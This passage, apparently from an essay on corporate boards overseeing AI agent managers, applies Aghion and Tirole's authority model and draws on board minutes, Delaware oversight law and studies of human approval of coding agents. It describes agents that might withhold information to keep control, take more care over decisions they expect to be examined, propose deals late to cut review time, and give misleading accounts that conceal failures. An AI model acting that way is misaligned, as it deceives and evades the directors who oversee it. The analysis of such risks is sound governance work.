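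Giving up control raises the board's payoff from 0.62 to 0.94, even though the board then decides almost nothing for itself. Directors who act sensibly at every step could therefore end up with little more than nominal control.

Most of the change in real authority comes from what the agent knows. An agent no closer to the board's aims than the human manager would still have real authority of 0.78. A human manager as close to the board's aims as the agent (α = 0.95), but no better informed than before (e = 0.6), would have only 0.34.

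### When the board trusts the agent too much

The board decided how much to investigate by assuming that α was 0.95. If α is really 0.7, the board still investigates very little, and it gains 0.71 instead of the 0.94 it expected. Over 100 decisions, it approves about 93 proposals without being informed. It expects about 5 of these to differ from what it would have chosen if informed, but 28 of them differ.

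Little of this shortfall comes from the lack of checking. A board that knew the true α would become informed 31% of the time and gain 0.74, only 0.03 more. The rest arises because the agent is less suitable than the board thought and its mistakes are hard to find. Even so, the board does better than it did with the human manager, because the agent knows much more.

The damage looks mild because a bad proposal in this example earns nothing. If each bad proposal instead lost the company five times what a good one earns, a board that believes α is 0.95 would investigate more, with E at 0.31, and expect to gain 0.74. If α is really 0.7, the board would lose 0.29 on average, and would do better to refuse every proposal it hadn't investigated. Misplaced trust therefore matters most where a single decision can do serious harm, which is a reason for the board to reserve such decisions for itself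 even when the agent has a good record.

A board that makes many decisions may discover its mistake. In 100 decisions it would be informed about roughly six and could compare the agent's proposals with its own favourites. If α is really 0.7, there is only a 12% chance that all six match. But a mismatch or two wouldn't prove the board had made a mistake, since even with α at 0.95 there is a 26% chance of at least one. The comparison also fails if the agent can tell which proposals the directors will examine and takes more care over those.

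### More decisions, more directors and less time

A board that oversees many managers has to divide its effort among them. For m identical managers, Aghion and Tirole replace g′(E) with g′(mE), so attending to one manager makes it harder to attend to the others. With ten of the human managers in the example, the board's chance of being informed about any one of them falls from 52% to about 5%, and each manager's real authority rises from 0.29 to 0.57. Boards of large companies with human managers have probably long been in this position. With ten of the AI agents in the example, the chance would fall from 6% to 0.6%.

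Extra directors help less than the time budget suggests. Suppose ten people own the company equally and investigate separately. Each does all the work of their own investigation but gets only a tenth of the benefit. With one human manager, the chance that at least one owner becomes informed is about 31%, compared with 52% for a single owner. Outside directors usually own much less than a tenth of a large company, although they also have reasons to work because they fear lawsuits and care about their reputations.

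Urgency also leads to quick approval. In another version of the model, each day of investigation loses a day's profit from a project that will eventually become obsolete. If the directors have about a 10% chance per day of learning the truth at first, and interest rates are negligible, they should immediately approve any project that would last less than 40 days when α is 0.8, or less than 190 days when α is 0.95. A trusted agent could therefore get projects lasting several months approved without investigation.

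In all these versions, the board either knows what every project is worth or knows nothing. In practice, directors usually choose from a list that someone else has prepared. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and argues that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers formally sign off. For example, an AI purchasing agent might offer the directors three steel suppliers that all suit its own way of measuring reliability, and the directors could study all three carefully without learning of a fourth.

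The worked example also simplifies the cost function. Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty would be infinitely costly to approach, which isn't true of E²/2. This matters little here because none of the boards in the table comes close to certainty.

### Would directors stay alert?

The worked example fixes e, the manager's effort to find good projects, but in the original model the manager chooses it. Human managers have less reason to look for projects if their boards often overrule them, so a board can do better by overruling them less. Aghion and Tirole therefore think some overload can be useful, since it reassures managers that their initiative won't be wasted.

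Boards have less need to avoid overruling AI agents than human managers. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI systems have no significant costs of effort beyond the cost of developing them. An agent is therefore less likely than a human to stop looking for good suppliers after the directors reject two of its proposals.

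But the humans may stop looking. Athey and colleagues adapt the model to a company that has both an AI and a human employee. The AI finds the company's best project with probability E and otherwise makes no recommendation. If the AI has the final say, the human chooses e, the probability of becoming informed, so that (1 − E)b = g′(e), where b is what the human gains from getting their own favourite project. A better AI makes the human's work less likely to count, so the human does less of it, which Athey and colleagues describe as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel". With b = 1 and the same quadratic costs as before, the human becomes informed 60% of the time when E is 0.4, but only 10% of the time when E is 0.9.

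A mediocre AI can then leave the company worse off than having no AI. Suppose the project the human likes best is also the best one for the company 90% of the time. Without an AI, the human investigates fully and the company's payoff is 0.9. An AI that finds the best project 40% of the time lowers the payoff to 0.72, because the human investigates much less. If the AI has the final say, the company gains from having it only if it finds the best project more than 89% of the time. Athey and colleagues conclude that some companies should choose a less reliable AI than they could have, or even one biased against the human's wishes, so that the human has a reason to keep investigating.

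Directors would be in a similar position to that employee if shareholders relied on them to catch what the agents miss. Athey and colleagues' basic model therefore helps explain why directors might stop paying attention, but it assumes that the AI serves the company whenever it knows enough to do so. A board can't assume this of its agent managers, whose aims may differ from the company's.

Higher fees might keep directors alert, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports a result by Bastani and Cachon that supervisors need more pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. It adds that even motivated supervisors can review only so much, and that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare errors. A more accurate agent can also make more errors in total if it handles more work. If 10 of the manufacturer's 300 contracts are bad, a better agent that halves the error rate but signs 900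 contracts will sign 15 bad ones.

Directors may also get worse at investigating. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the skills that oversight needs. It connects this to the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its human operator is to step in. The paper also cites reports of "approval fatigue" among users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step. Much of its evidence comes from programmers and other individual users. Directors who meet a few times a year may tire less, but they also get less practice.

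In Aghion and Tirole's model, lost skill raises the cost of investigation. If that cost doubled over several years, a board with α at 0.95 would become informed 3% of the time, down from 6%, and might not notice the difference. The loss would show when the directors learned that α was really 0.7, because they would then choose to become informed roughly 15% of the time, instead of the 31% they would have chosen with their old skills.

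### Why might a manager withhold information?

A manager can make the board's investigation easier by sharing what it knows, but it may not want to. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager under the board's authority shares early information only if β is greater than e. β is the share of its own benefit that the manager can expect if the board picks the board's favourite project, and e is the probability that the manager learns which project it prefers itself. A human manager with β at 0.8 and e at 0.6 gains from an informed board, which may find a good project when the manager has found none. An AI manager with e at 0.99 would share only if β were above 0.99, because it almost always has a favourite already and an informed board is mostly a risk to its plans.

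*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) starts from the fact that boards both advise and monitor chief executives. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but an informed board also interferes more. If he values being in charge, he shares information only while the better advice is worth more to him than the control he expects to lose. Independent directors interfere more readily, so he stops sharing information with them once the board is independent enough.

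Shareholders may therefore prefer a friendlier board that interferes less but knows more. Adams and Ferreira suggest that companies could also assign advising and monitoring to separate groups, as companies do in countries with supervisory boards. The chief executive could then ask one group for advice without giving the other information it could use to overrule him.

This reasoning applies to an AI agent only if the agent acts as though it values control. In the model, a chief executive who cares little about control shares everything with even the most independent board, so a company with such an agent could have strict directors without losing information. But training might produce an agent that tries to avoid interruptions to its plans. Such an agent might also gain little from directors' advice, as *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* suggests of human executives who use AI.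 In that case, even a modest preference for control could lead it to withhold information.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. The company can record an agent's messages and actions without the agent's cooperation, which gives the board one advantage it lacks with a human chief executive.

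### Do companies that wait for approval lose to those that don't?

Even a board that wanted to investigate more might fear falling behind rivals that didn't. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose influence over the economy without any AI trying to seize power. As AI systems come to make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, companies will face pressure to give them authority. Companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind, possibly until they can no longer compete. Like Kolt, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour at such speed and scale.

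Competition could drive out oversight that is worth having. Suppose two manufacturers use the same AI purchasing agent. The first lets the agent sign contracts immediately. The second requires its directors to approve large purchases, and the delay loses it $3 million a year in missed discounts. But this review also prevents a mistake that would cost $50 million and has a 10% chance of happening each year. Preventing it saves $5 million a year on average, so the second company has made the better choice. Yet the first has a 59% chance of getting through five years without the mistake. It would then be $15 million ahead, and investors might well conclude that it had the better board. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that companies will find it rational to deploy AI whose work nobody has verified.

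The strength of this pressure depends on how much approval costs, which Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate. If the missed discounts came to $30,000 a year, they would hardly affect the careful company.

Critics reply that owners don't want to lose control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition gives people no reason to let AI systems own capital. An owner can let an AI make as much money as possible, with no oversight, and still keep the profits. If the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its owners want, the owners could also ask it whether they were about to lose power. On this view, power is more likely to end up with a few rich people than with AI.

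The reply is convincing about who gets the profits, but it doesn't show that the board would keep control, since its own example is a company that nobody oversees. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects humans to make almost none of the decisions and welcomes this if AI is well aligned, since people can be selfish and incompetent. In the worked example, too, a board with the right beliefs about its agent was happy to let it decide. The danger is that the board may be wrong about α, and the essay accepts that there is more reason to worry if alignment remains unsolved. Small shareholders may want control but have little reason to pay for it, because each would get only a tiny part of the benefit.

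Insurers and regulators could make all competing companies pay for oversight. If the hasty manufacturer's insurer covered the $50 million mistake, it might charge about $5 million a year more than it would charge the careful manufacturer. Skipping approval would then cost more every year, even when nothing went wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also treats rigorous liability pricing as a defence against losing human control. But an insurer would have to distinguish directors who examine purchases from those who merely sign them off.

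A regulator would have the same difficulty. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the EU's AI Act as requiring effective human oversight, including the ability to interpret, override and reverse what a system does. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A system that buys steel would probably not count as high-risk.

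Kulveit and colleagues regard such rules mainly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries without it may grow faster. Giving humans only nominal control would be an especially cheap way to comply. For example, a company could pay ten directors to approve every decision within an hour, with almost no delay to its work.

The most practical reply is that few decisions need to be fast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* accepts that people can't approve every action an agent takes. It recommends requiring human approval at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and requiring fewer approvals once an agent has proved reliable. A purchasing agent could then reorder bolts in seconds, while a merger that takes nine months to negotiate could wait two weeks for the board.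 The careful manufacturer's $3 million cost would fall sharply if only its few most dangerous purchases had to wait.

This greatly weakens the argument that competition forces boards to give up control, at least over large decisions. But it leaves Aghion and Tirole's argument largely intact, because directors who have two weeks to examine a merger may not use them if they trust the agent. Thousands of small, fast decisions can also limit the board's options when a large one comes up. If the agent has spent a year letting contracts with other suppliers lapse, the directors may have only one realistic answer when it proposes to buy the remaining supplier.

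The manager also influences how much time the board has to investigate a proposal. Aghion and Tirole point out that a manager whose favourite project differs from the board's may gain by proposing it late. They add that a sensible board would treat lateness as a warning and investigate more closely. The manufacturer's directors could ask when the agent first considered a deal. If it began work on the purchase in January and sent them the papers two days before a June deadline, they should be suspicious, even if the price is good.

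## How often do boards and human reviewers say no?

Boards rarely reject a human chief executive's proposals, so a board that approved nearly everything an AI agent proposed would look much like an ordinary one. People who review machines' work rarely reject it either. How often either group says no depends heavily on what it has to approve and when the proposal reaches it.

### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

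Board meetings are private, so most researchers infer what directors do from public events such as the departure of a chief executive. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, used minutes instead. Eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake each gave them a year of uncensored minutes from between 2007 and 2009, covering 402 meetings of boards and their committees in total. Schwartz-Ziv coded 2,459 items, recording details such as whether the board made a decision, how many options it had and whether it followed the chief executive.

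The boards rejected about 1% of management's proposals outright and another 1.5% in part, or about 2.5% altogether. The rate was 1% on business issues and 4.5% on staff and benefits. In 99% of decisions, the directors had a single proposal to accept or reject.

Some directors asked for alternatives, but they usually wanted management to say which one it preferred. One board was given a real choice between two sets of assumptions that would greatly change the company's accounts. The directors refused to choose and told the people who disagreed to settle on one set. They took a position only after several months, when they had no other option. An AI agent could easily offer directors ten steel suppliers instead of one, but these directors might well have asked it which to pick.

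The boards were more active than their votes suggest. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of items, ranging from 1% in one company to 21% in another. They also took initiative on 8% of items. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's proposal.

Two of the companies asked their boards to approve expensive early retirement plans, and both boards did. One accepted a total cost without learning what it included. The other asked which employees would qualify and what kind of staff the company would hire to replace them, then waited until the next meeting for the answers and discussed them before approving the plan.

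Other decisions never came to a vote. When one company lost a major strategic partner, its chief executive negotiated with several candidates, chose one and informed the board. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. By contrast, a board in the same study spent parts of two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car and what type.

### What happens before the vote

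A board may rarely vote no because it and its chief executive settle their disagreements before voting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe two boards that both thought the proposed annual budget was far too high. One told the chief executive to prepare another with large cuts, which counted as a disagreement. The other board's chief executive said that interfering with his budget came close to a vote of no confidence in him, so the directors approved it, which counted as agreement.

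An AI agent probably couldn't make directors feel they had insulted it. But it could tell them that the cuts would lose the company a major customer, and if they couldn't check that claim, they might find it just as hard to resist.

Boards can also say no by replacing the manager. Four of the eleven companies changed their chief executive during the year or were in the process of doing so. At least two of these departures might have looked voluntary from outside, but the board had forced them. One chief executive stopped reporting the company's operating figures as they got worse. Over many months the directors came to agree that he was wrong for the job, and some told him so. He found a job elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. An agent manager can't leave for another job, so a board would have to remove it openly.

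These were mostly state-owned companies in one small country. Their directors earned between $185 and $350 per meeting, and their reappointment didn't depend on how well they or the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active. However, the chief executive could not be a director, and in that respect these companies resemble AI-run ones more than most American companies do.

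Evidence from China, where listed companies must disclose when a director dissents, helps explain why individual directors hold back. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* finds that independent directors are more likely to dissent after the chair who appointed them has left, or in the 60 days before the chair leaves. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao studied votes from 2004 to 2012 and found that directors with more reason to care about their careers dissented more. Dissenters later gained more seats on other boards.

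Open dissent also damages a listed company's image when the disagreement could have ended before the vote, Zhang argues in *All Relevant Parties Should Be Rational about Independent Directors' Negative Votes*. That gives Chinese boards another reason to bargain in private.

Directors might find it easier to reject an AI manager's proposals than a human's, because they would owe the AI no personal loyalty. But if the chair who appointed them also championed the AI, rejecting its proposals would still mean opposing the chair.

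Larger boards seem to object more. In the Israeli minutes, each extra director at a meeting made disagreement with the chief executive about 20% more likely and a split vote about 28% more likely. But directors who had argued against a proposal often still voted for it.

### Recruiters with AI advice

It is hard to tell from board minutes whether a refusal was right, but an experiment can show this if the researcher knows the correct answers. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested Athey and colleagues' theoretical prediction that people pay less attention as their AI gets better. He hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each of them 44 job applications to judge whether the candidates were good enough at maths for a software job. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he could score every decision.

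One group of recruiters worked alone. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and Dell'Acqua told them roughly how reliable it was. Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application when they worked alone or with the 85% AI, and around 30 seconds with the 75% AI. The better AI led to less effort than the worse one, but not clearly less than no AI.

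The effect on accuracy was much weaker. Recruiters were right 72% of the time without AI, 74% with the better AI and 75% with the worse one. The one-point difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance. It grows when the score accounts for the recruiters' confidence, but is still only borderline significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the result on time.

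Collins also points out that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. By overruling it, they introduced about 11 more errors per 100 applications than they corrected. Recruiters with the perfect AI knew that it was almost never wrong, but they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and they were mistaken every time.

A board could do similar damage by refusing proposals just to show that it is in charge. On a large matter such as a merger, its refusals should be better than the recruiters' were, because directors can spend weeks on the decision and pay for an outside valuation. They may also have information that the agent lacks, such as which shareholders would object. On routine supplier contracts, directors would have less of an advantage over the recruiters and might do better to accept the agent's proposals, unless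 they had reason to think its aims differed from the company's. That concern didn't apply to the recruiters' AI, which could be wrong but had no interest of its own in who got the job.

### Do people still say "I don't know"?

Besides approving or refusing a proposal, directors can say that they don't know enough yet and postpone the decision. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI, but the researchers had picked questions that it nearly always got wrong.

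In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with it declined 6%. In later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last experiment also showed the AI's answer automatically. The table gives the share of questions people declined in the last two experiments.

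| Condition | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Advice on request, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9% for people with it. Some people using AI must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without it.

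Financial incentives helped a little, in that people with access to AI consulted it less often and got more answers right, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues cite similar results from Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not remove the effect.

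A board that is unsure usually asks for more information, as the Israeli boards did on 8% of items. The board that questioned the early retirement plan had to wait until its next meeting for the answers. An AI agent could have answered within seconds, and the directors might then have approved the plan at the same meeting. Fast answers are normally an advantage, but directors would lose the weeks in which one of them might have checked the figures with somebody else.

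The effect could be smaller on a real board. Nobody has tested whether people become as reluctant to admit ignorance when the AI is usually right, as a company's agent would presumably be. The participants also answered alone, with only 10 cents at stake per question. On a board, a single director who admits to not understanding can persuade the others to postpone a decision or hire an expert. This protection is weaker if all ten directors have read the same fluent paper by the agent and feel equally sure of it.

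### How people approve and interrupt coding agents

The largest body of data on people supervising AI agents comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked users for permission before acting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, almost exactly the rate at which the Israeli boards approved their chief executives' proposals. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

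Most individual requests are probably harmless, so 97% could be about right. To see whether people would notice a dangerous one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Still, most of them approved a command that was meant to be obvious.

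A board is unlikely to face 50 requests in one sitting unless it has reserved too many small decisions for itself. If it does, the last contracts on its list might get little more attention than the testers' later requests did.

The high rejection rate for plans is more encouraging. A plan arrives before the work starts, when it is easy to change, and the user generally knows what the work is for. Many of the rejections may be requests for a better version. By contrast, the Israeli board learned about its company's new strategic partner after the chief executive had chosen one. The manufacturer's directors would probably have more influence by discussing the agent's purchasing plan for the next quarter than by approving its contracts one at a time.

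### Do experienced users intervene when it matters?

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises with experience, from about 5% to 9%. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

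Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy as users gain experience, from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

There is good evidence that experienced users change how they supervise, but less that they intervene at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious harm, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

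Some of the increase may also come from people objecting in a different way. New users can deny a permission request instead of interrupting, but experienced users who have turned those requests off can object only by interrupting. The Decoder points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps alone.

Claude Code's users interrupt more often on complex tasks, but Anthropic found the opposite pattern among agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of those agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67% on highly complex ones. One explanation Anthropic gives is that checking every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. A board would have the same problem with a complicated acquisition, which might take an agent thousands of steps before the directors saw a proposal.

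Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The averages don't show whether the staff had fewer mistakes to correct or had become less watchful.

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. A programmer watching the screen can step in when the agent fails to ask a question, but directors who meet every few months would depend much more on the agent's judgement about when to consult them. They could hire someone to watch the agents between meetings, and that person's position would be much closer to the programmer's than to the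 directors'.

Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. This is close to how a board and its management are supposed to divide their work. But the agent took only about ten actions per instruction before the user could respond, while a board might have to wait until its next quarterly meeting.

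Users also got better results when they knew the subject. Anthropic had Claude rate each user's expertise in the task and judge whether the session had succeeded. Novices' sessions had a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users through experts. Experts may differ from novices in other ways, and Claude's ratings of its own users may be unreliable. But if the pattern holds for companies, a working knowledge of purchasing would give the manufacturer's directors most of the benefit, even if the agent knew more about steel than they did. It would also be worth having at least one director who had worked in purchasing.

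## How could a board find out what agent managers have decided?

A director who once worked in purchasing can judge a steel contract well, but only if she knows it exists. Delaware law requires directors to make an honest attempt to keep themselves informed. A board that wanted to control agent managers would need to do much more than that, including choosing carefully who reports to it and sending auditors to check some of the agents' decisions from start to finish.

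### What the law requires

The rule comes from a case about Caremark, a health care company. US law bans health care providers from paying for referrals of patients on the government's Medicare and Medicaid programmes. After an investigation into such payments, a Caremark subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to mail fraud, and Caremark agreed to pay about $164 million. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice.

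In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), Chancellor Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate information and reporting system. Read broadly, a 1963 ruling would have let them wait until something made them suspicious, but Allen rejected that reading. Directors can decide how much detail the system should give them, and they don't have to know everything about the business. Allen considered the shareholders' claims weak and approved a modest settlement.

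Under the Delaware Supreme Court's *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then consciously failed to monitor them. Either way, liability requires bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

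This is a low standard. In *Stone*, the bank AmSouth had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. A federal agency had found the board's oversight of its anti-money-laundering programme inadequate. The shareholders, who had conceded that the directors had seen no warning signs, still lost.

Courts are stricter about risks that are "mission critical" to a company. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Skadden's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) explains that managers had received test reports of listeria in the company's plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular time to discuss it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the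 lawsuit proceed because the directors had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for the board to monitor food safety.

If the manufacturer makes car brakes, its board therefore needs regular reports on whether the steel is safe. The board probably has no duty to find out whether its agent overpaid for the steel by 20%. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* notes that Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they ignored red flags in bad faith or the company broke the law. Even claims about lawbreaking proceed mainly when the facts are egregious and follow a corporate disaster, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*. A board could therefore satisfy *Caremark* while having only nominal control of the company's purchasing.

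### When software decides what the board hears

Companies increasingly use AI to look for fraud, screen payments and filter employees' complaints. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), the law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that this changes how directors can show good faith, but not the legal standard. If the software misses a problem, the directors receive no warning, so they can't have consciously ignored one.

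Directors might, however, see signs that the monitoring software itself is failing and ignore them. Suppose the software flags about twelve suspicious contracts every quarter for a year, then only two the next quarter, although the agent is signing twice as many contracts and suppliers are complaining more. Matera would treat the drop as a red flag about the monitoring. Directors who saw those numbers and did nothing could be liable, even if they never learned which contracts were bad.

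Matera, in *Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), advises boards to make a manager clearly responsible for any AI system, get regular reports on it, review its performance and limits periodically, and have a reliable way to learn of problems. Directors don't need to understand how the model works internally.

Mojica, in *AI In The C-Suite*, worries that this protects directors too well. She imagines that Caremark's board had used an AI system that caught only 40% of illegal payments. The directors might escape liability simply because they had a system. On Matera's account, that protection would weaken once they learned how little the system caught, which gives them a reason not to ask.

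### Does an AI count as an expert?

Under Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. The section also protects them when they rely in good faith on information from "any other person", if they reasonably believe the matter is within that person's expertise and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

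Mojica argues that an AI fits none of these categories neatly, because it is not an officer, an employee, a committee or a person. All the cases under the section so far have involved information from humans. Directors might reply that an agent's purchasing log is a company record, and the section doesn't say a human must have written it. That argument is stronger for a list of payments than for the agent's opinion that a supplier is financially sound.

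Hiring a human expert to examine the agent's work is safer. But Mojica also asks whether directors are protected if the expert relied on AI, and no court seems to have answered that question. Matera stresses that the law protects reliance only if it is informed. By that standard, directors should be better protected if their accountant tested the agent's figures than if the accountant asked another AI and forwarded the reply.

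### Who should report to the board?

Agents could report through a human chief executive, whom directors can question. The chief executive must also pass serious warnings upward, because the Delaware Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers, and not only directors, owe a duty of oversight. An agent that does an officer's work without being an officer owes no such duty. But a chief executive who learns about the contracts from the agent's summaries can only pass on what those summaries contain. A chief executive who persuaded the board to adopt the agents may also be slow to report that they are failing.

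If the agents reported straight to the board, no executive could hold back bad news, as executives at Blue Bell allegedly did. A director could ask an agent about any contract and get an answer in seconds. But the agent would still choose what to tell the board, and a director can't ask about a contract they don't know exists.

The board could also hire and pay its own auditors, who would answer only to it and whom only it could dismiss. They would choose which decisions to examine, and no agent or executive could revoke their access to the records. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* (2026) similarly recommends internal audits, independent assessments or compliance tests to show that controls over high-risk AI exist in practice.

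*The Ungovernable Machine* notes that boards normally depend on management for technical audits. If agents ran the company, they would be auditing themselves. A sensible board would probably use all three reporting lines. Routine reports would come through the chief executive and urgent ones directly from the agents, but only the board's own auditors would give it information that management had not selected.

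Even good auditors can't help a board that ignores their warnings. At Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, the audit committee allegedly received years of warnings from auditors about irregular transactions and failed to act. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the court refused to accept as a defence that the company simply had an audit committee.

### Why is management's own summary weak evidence?

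Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and that management reported to the board on safety only occasionally, on its own initiative, and with only favourable or strategic information. Employees had no internal reporting system for bringing safety concerns to the board. The directors' lawyers pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value".

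The Delaware Court of Chancery let the main oversight claims against the directors proceed in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra.

A favourable summary from an agent is weak evidence of good management because a board would probably receive one either way. Suppose the directors think there is a 10% chance that their agent is managing badly. A good agent sends a favourable summary 95% of the time. A bad one does so 85% of the time, because it overlooks its mistakes or leaves them out. After reading a favourable summary, the directors should still think there is about a 9% chance of bad management.

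Suppose auditors compare the contracts with bank and delivery records, a check that a good agent passes 95% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If the agent passes, the chance that it is a bad manager falls to about 3%. The figures are invented, but they show why a board should prefer evidence that a bad manager would find hard to produce.

Summaries also tend to report the wrong measures. *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents* (Bernhardt, 2026) advises boards to measure what changed in the organisation because an agent acted, instead of how many tasks it completed. A board can learn more about how well the purchasing agent managed from whether the factory ran out of steel than from the 300 contracts the agent signed.

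Several other channels could give the manufacturer's board information that its agents had not chosen:

| Channel | What it might reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Offers the agent rejected, its messages to suppliers | Anything it did outside the systems that keep records |
| Bank data | Payments without a contract, many payments to one supplier | Whether the price was fair |
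| Staff | Steel that arrives late or cracks | Decisions that don't affect the factory yet |
| Customers and suppliers | Faulty brakes, a complaint from a losing bidder | Problems that nobody outside has noticed |
| Outside auditors | Invoices that don't match the stock | Most individual contracts, because they check samples |

These channels are independent only if the agents don't control them. An agent that sorts staff complaints could remove the ones about itself, even by mistake. Employees may also use agents that the company never approved, which Bernhardt calls a critical blind spot. Those agents wouldn't appear in any official record, although bank data might show what they bought.

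### Auditing a single decision

Suppose the manufacturer's auditors choose a $180,000 order for steel brackets. The agent bought them from Supplier B, although Supplier A had offered a price 6% lower. The auditors could investigate in five steps:

1. **Find the record.** The agents' log should be tamper-resistant. One method is to give each entry a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later code. The auditors keep copies of the codes where management can't reach them, so they would notice. They also compare the log with bank payments, because a perfectly preserved log can still omit a purchase.
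2. **Identify the agent and its permissions.** The auditors need to know which agent placed the order, which version of the model it used, what its instructions were and how much it could spend. The log has to keep these details even if the agent no longer exists.
3. **Recover what the agent saw.** This includes every offer, email and web page it used. The auditors also ask Supplier A for its own copy of the offer. They might find that the agent had read an old price list and never saw the lower price.
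4. **Read its reasons.** The auditors compare what the agent told the board with the reasoning it wrote while it was deciding. In both, it says it chose Supplier B because B could deliver in 5 days and A needed 12.
5. **Replay the decision.** The auditors give the same inputs to the same version of the agent, in a test system that can't place real orders. They do this perhaps 20 times, because an agent may not choose the same supplier every time.

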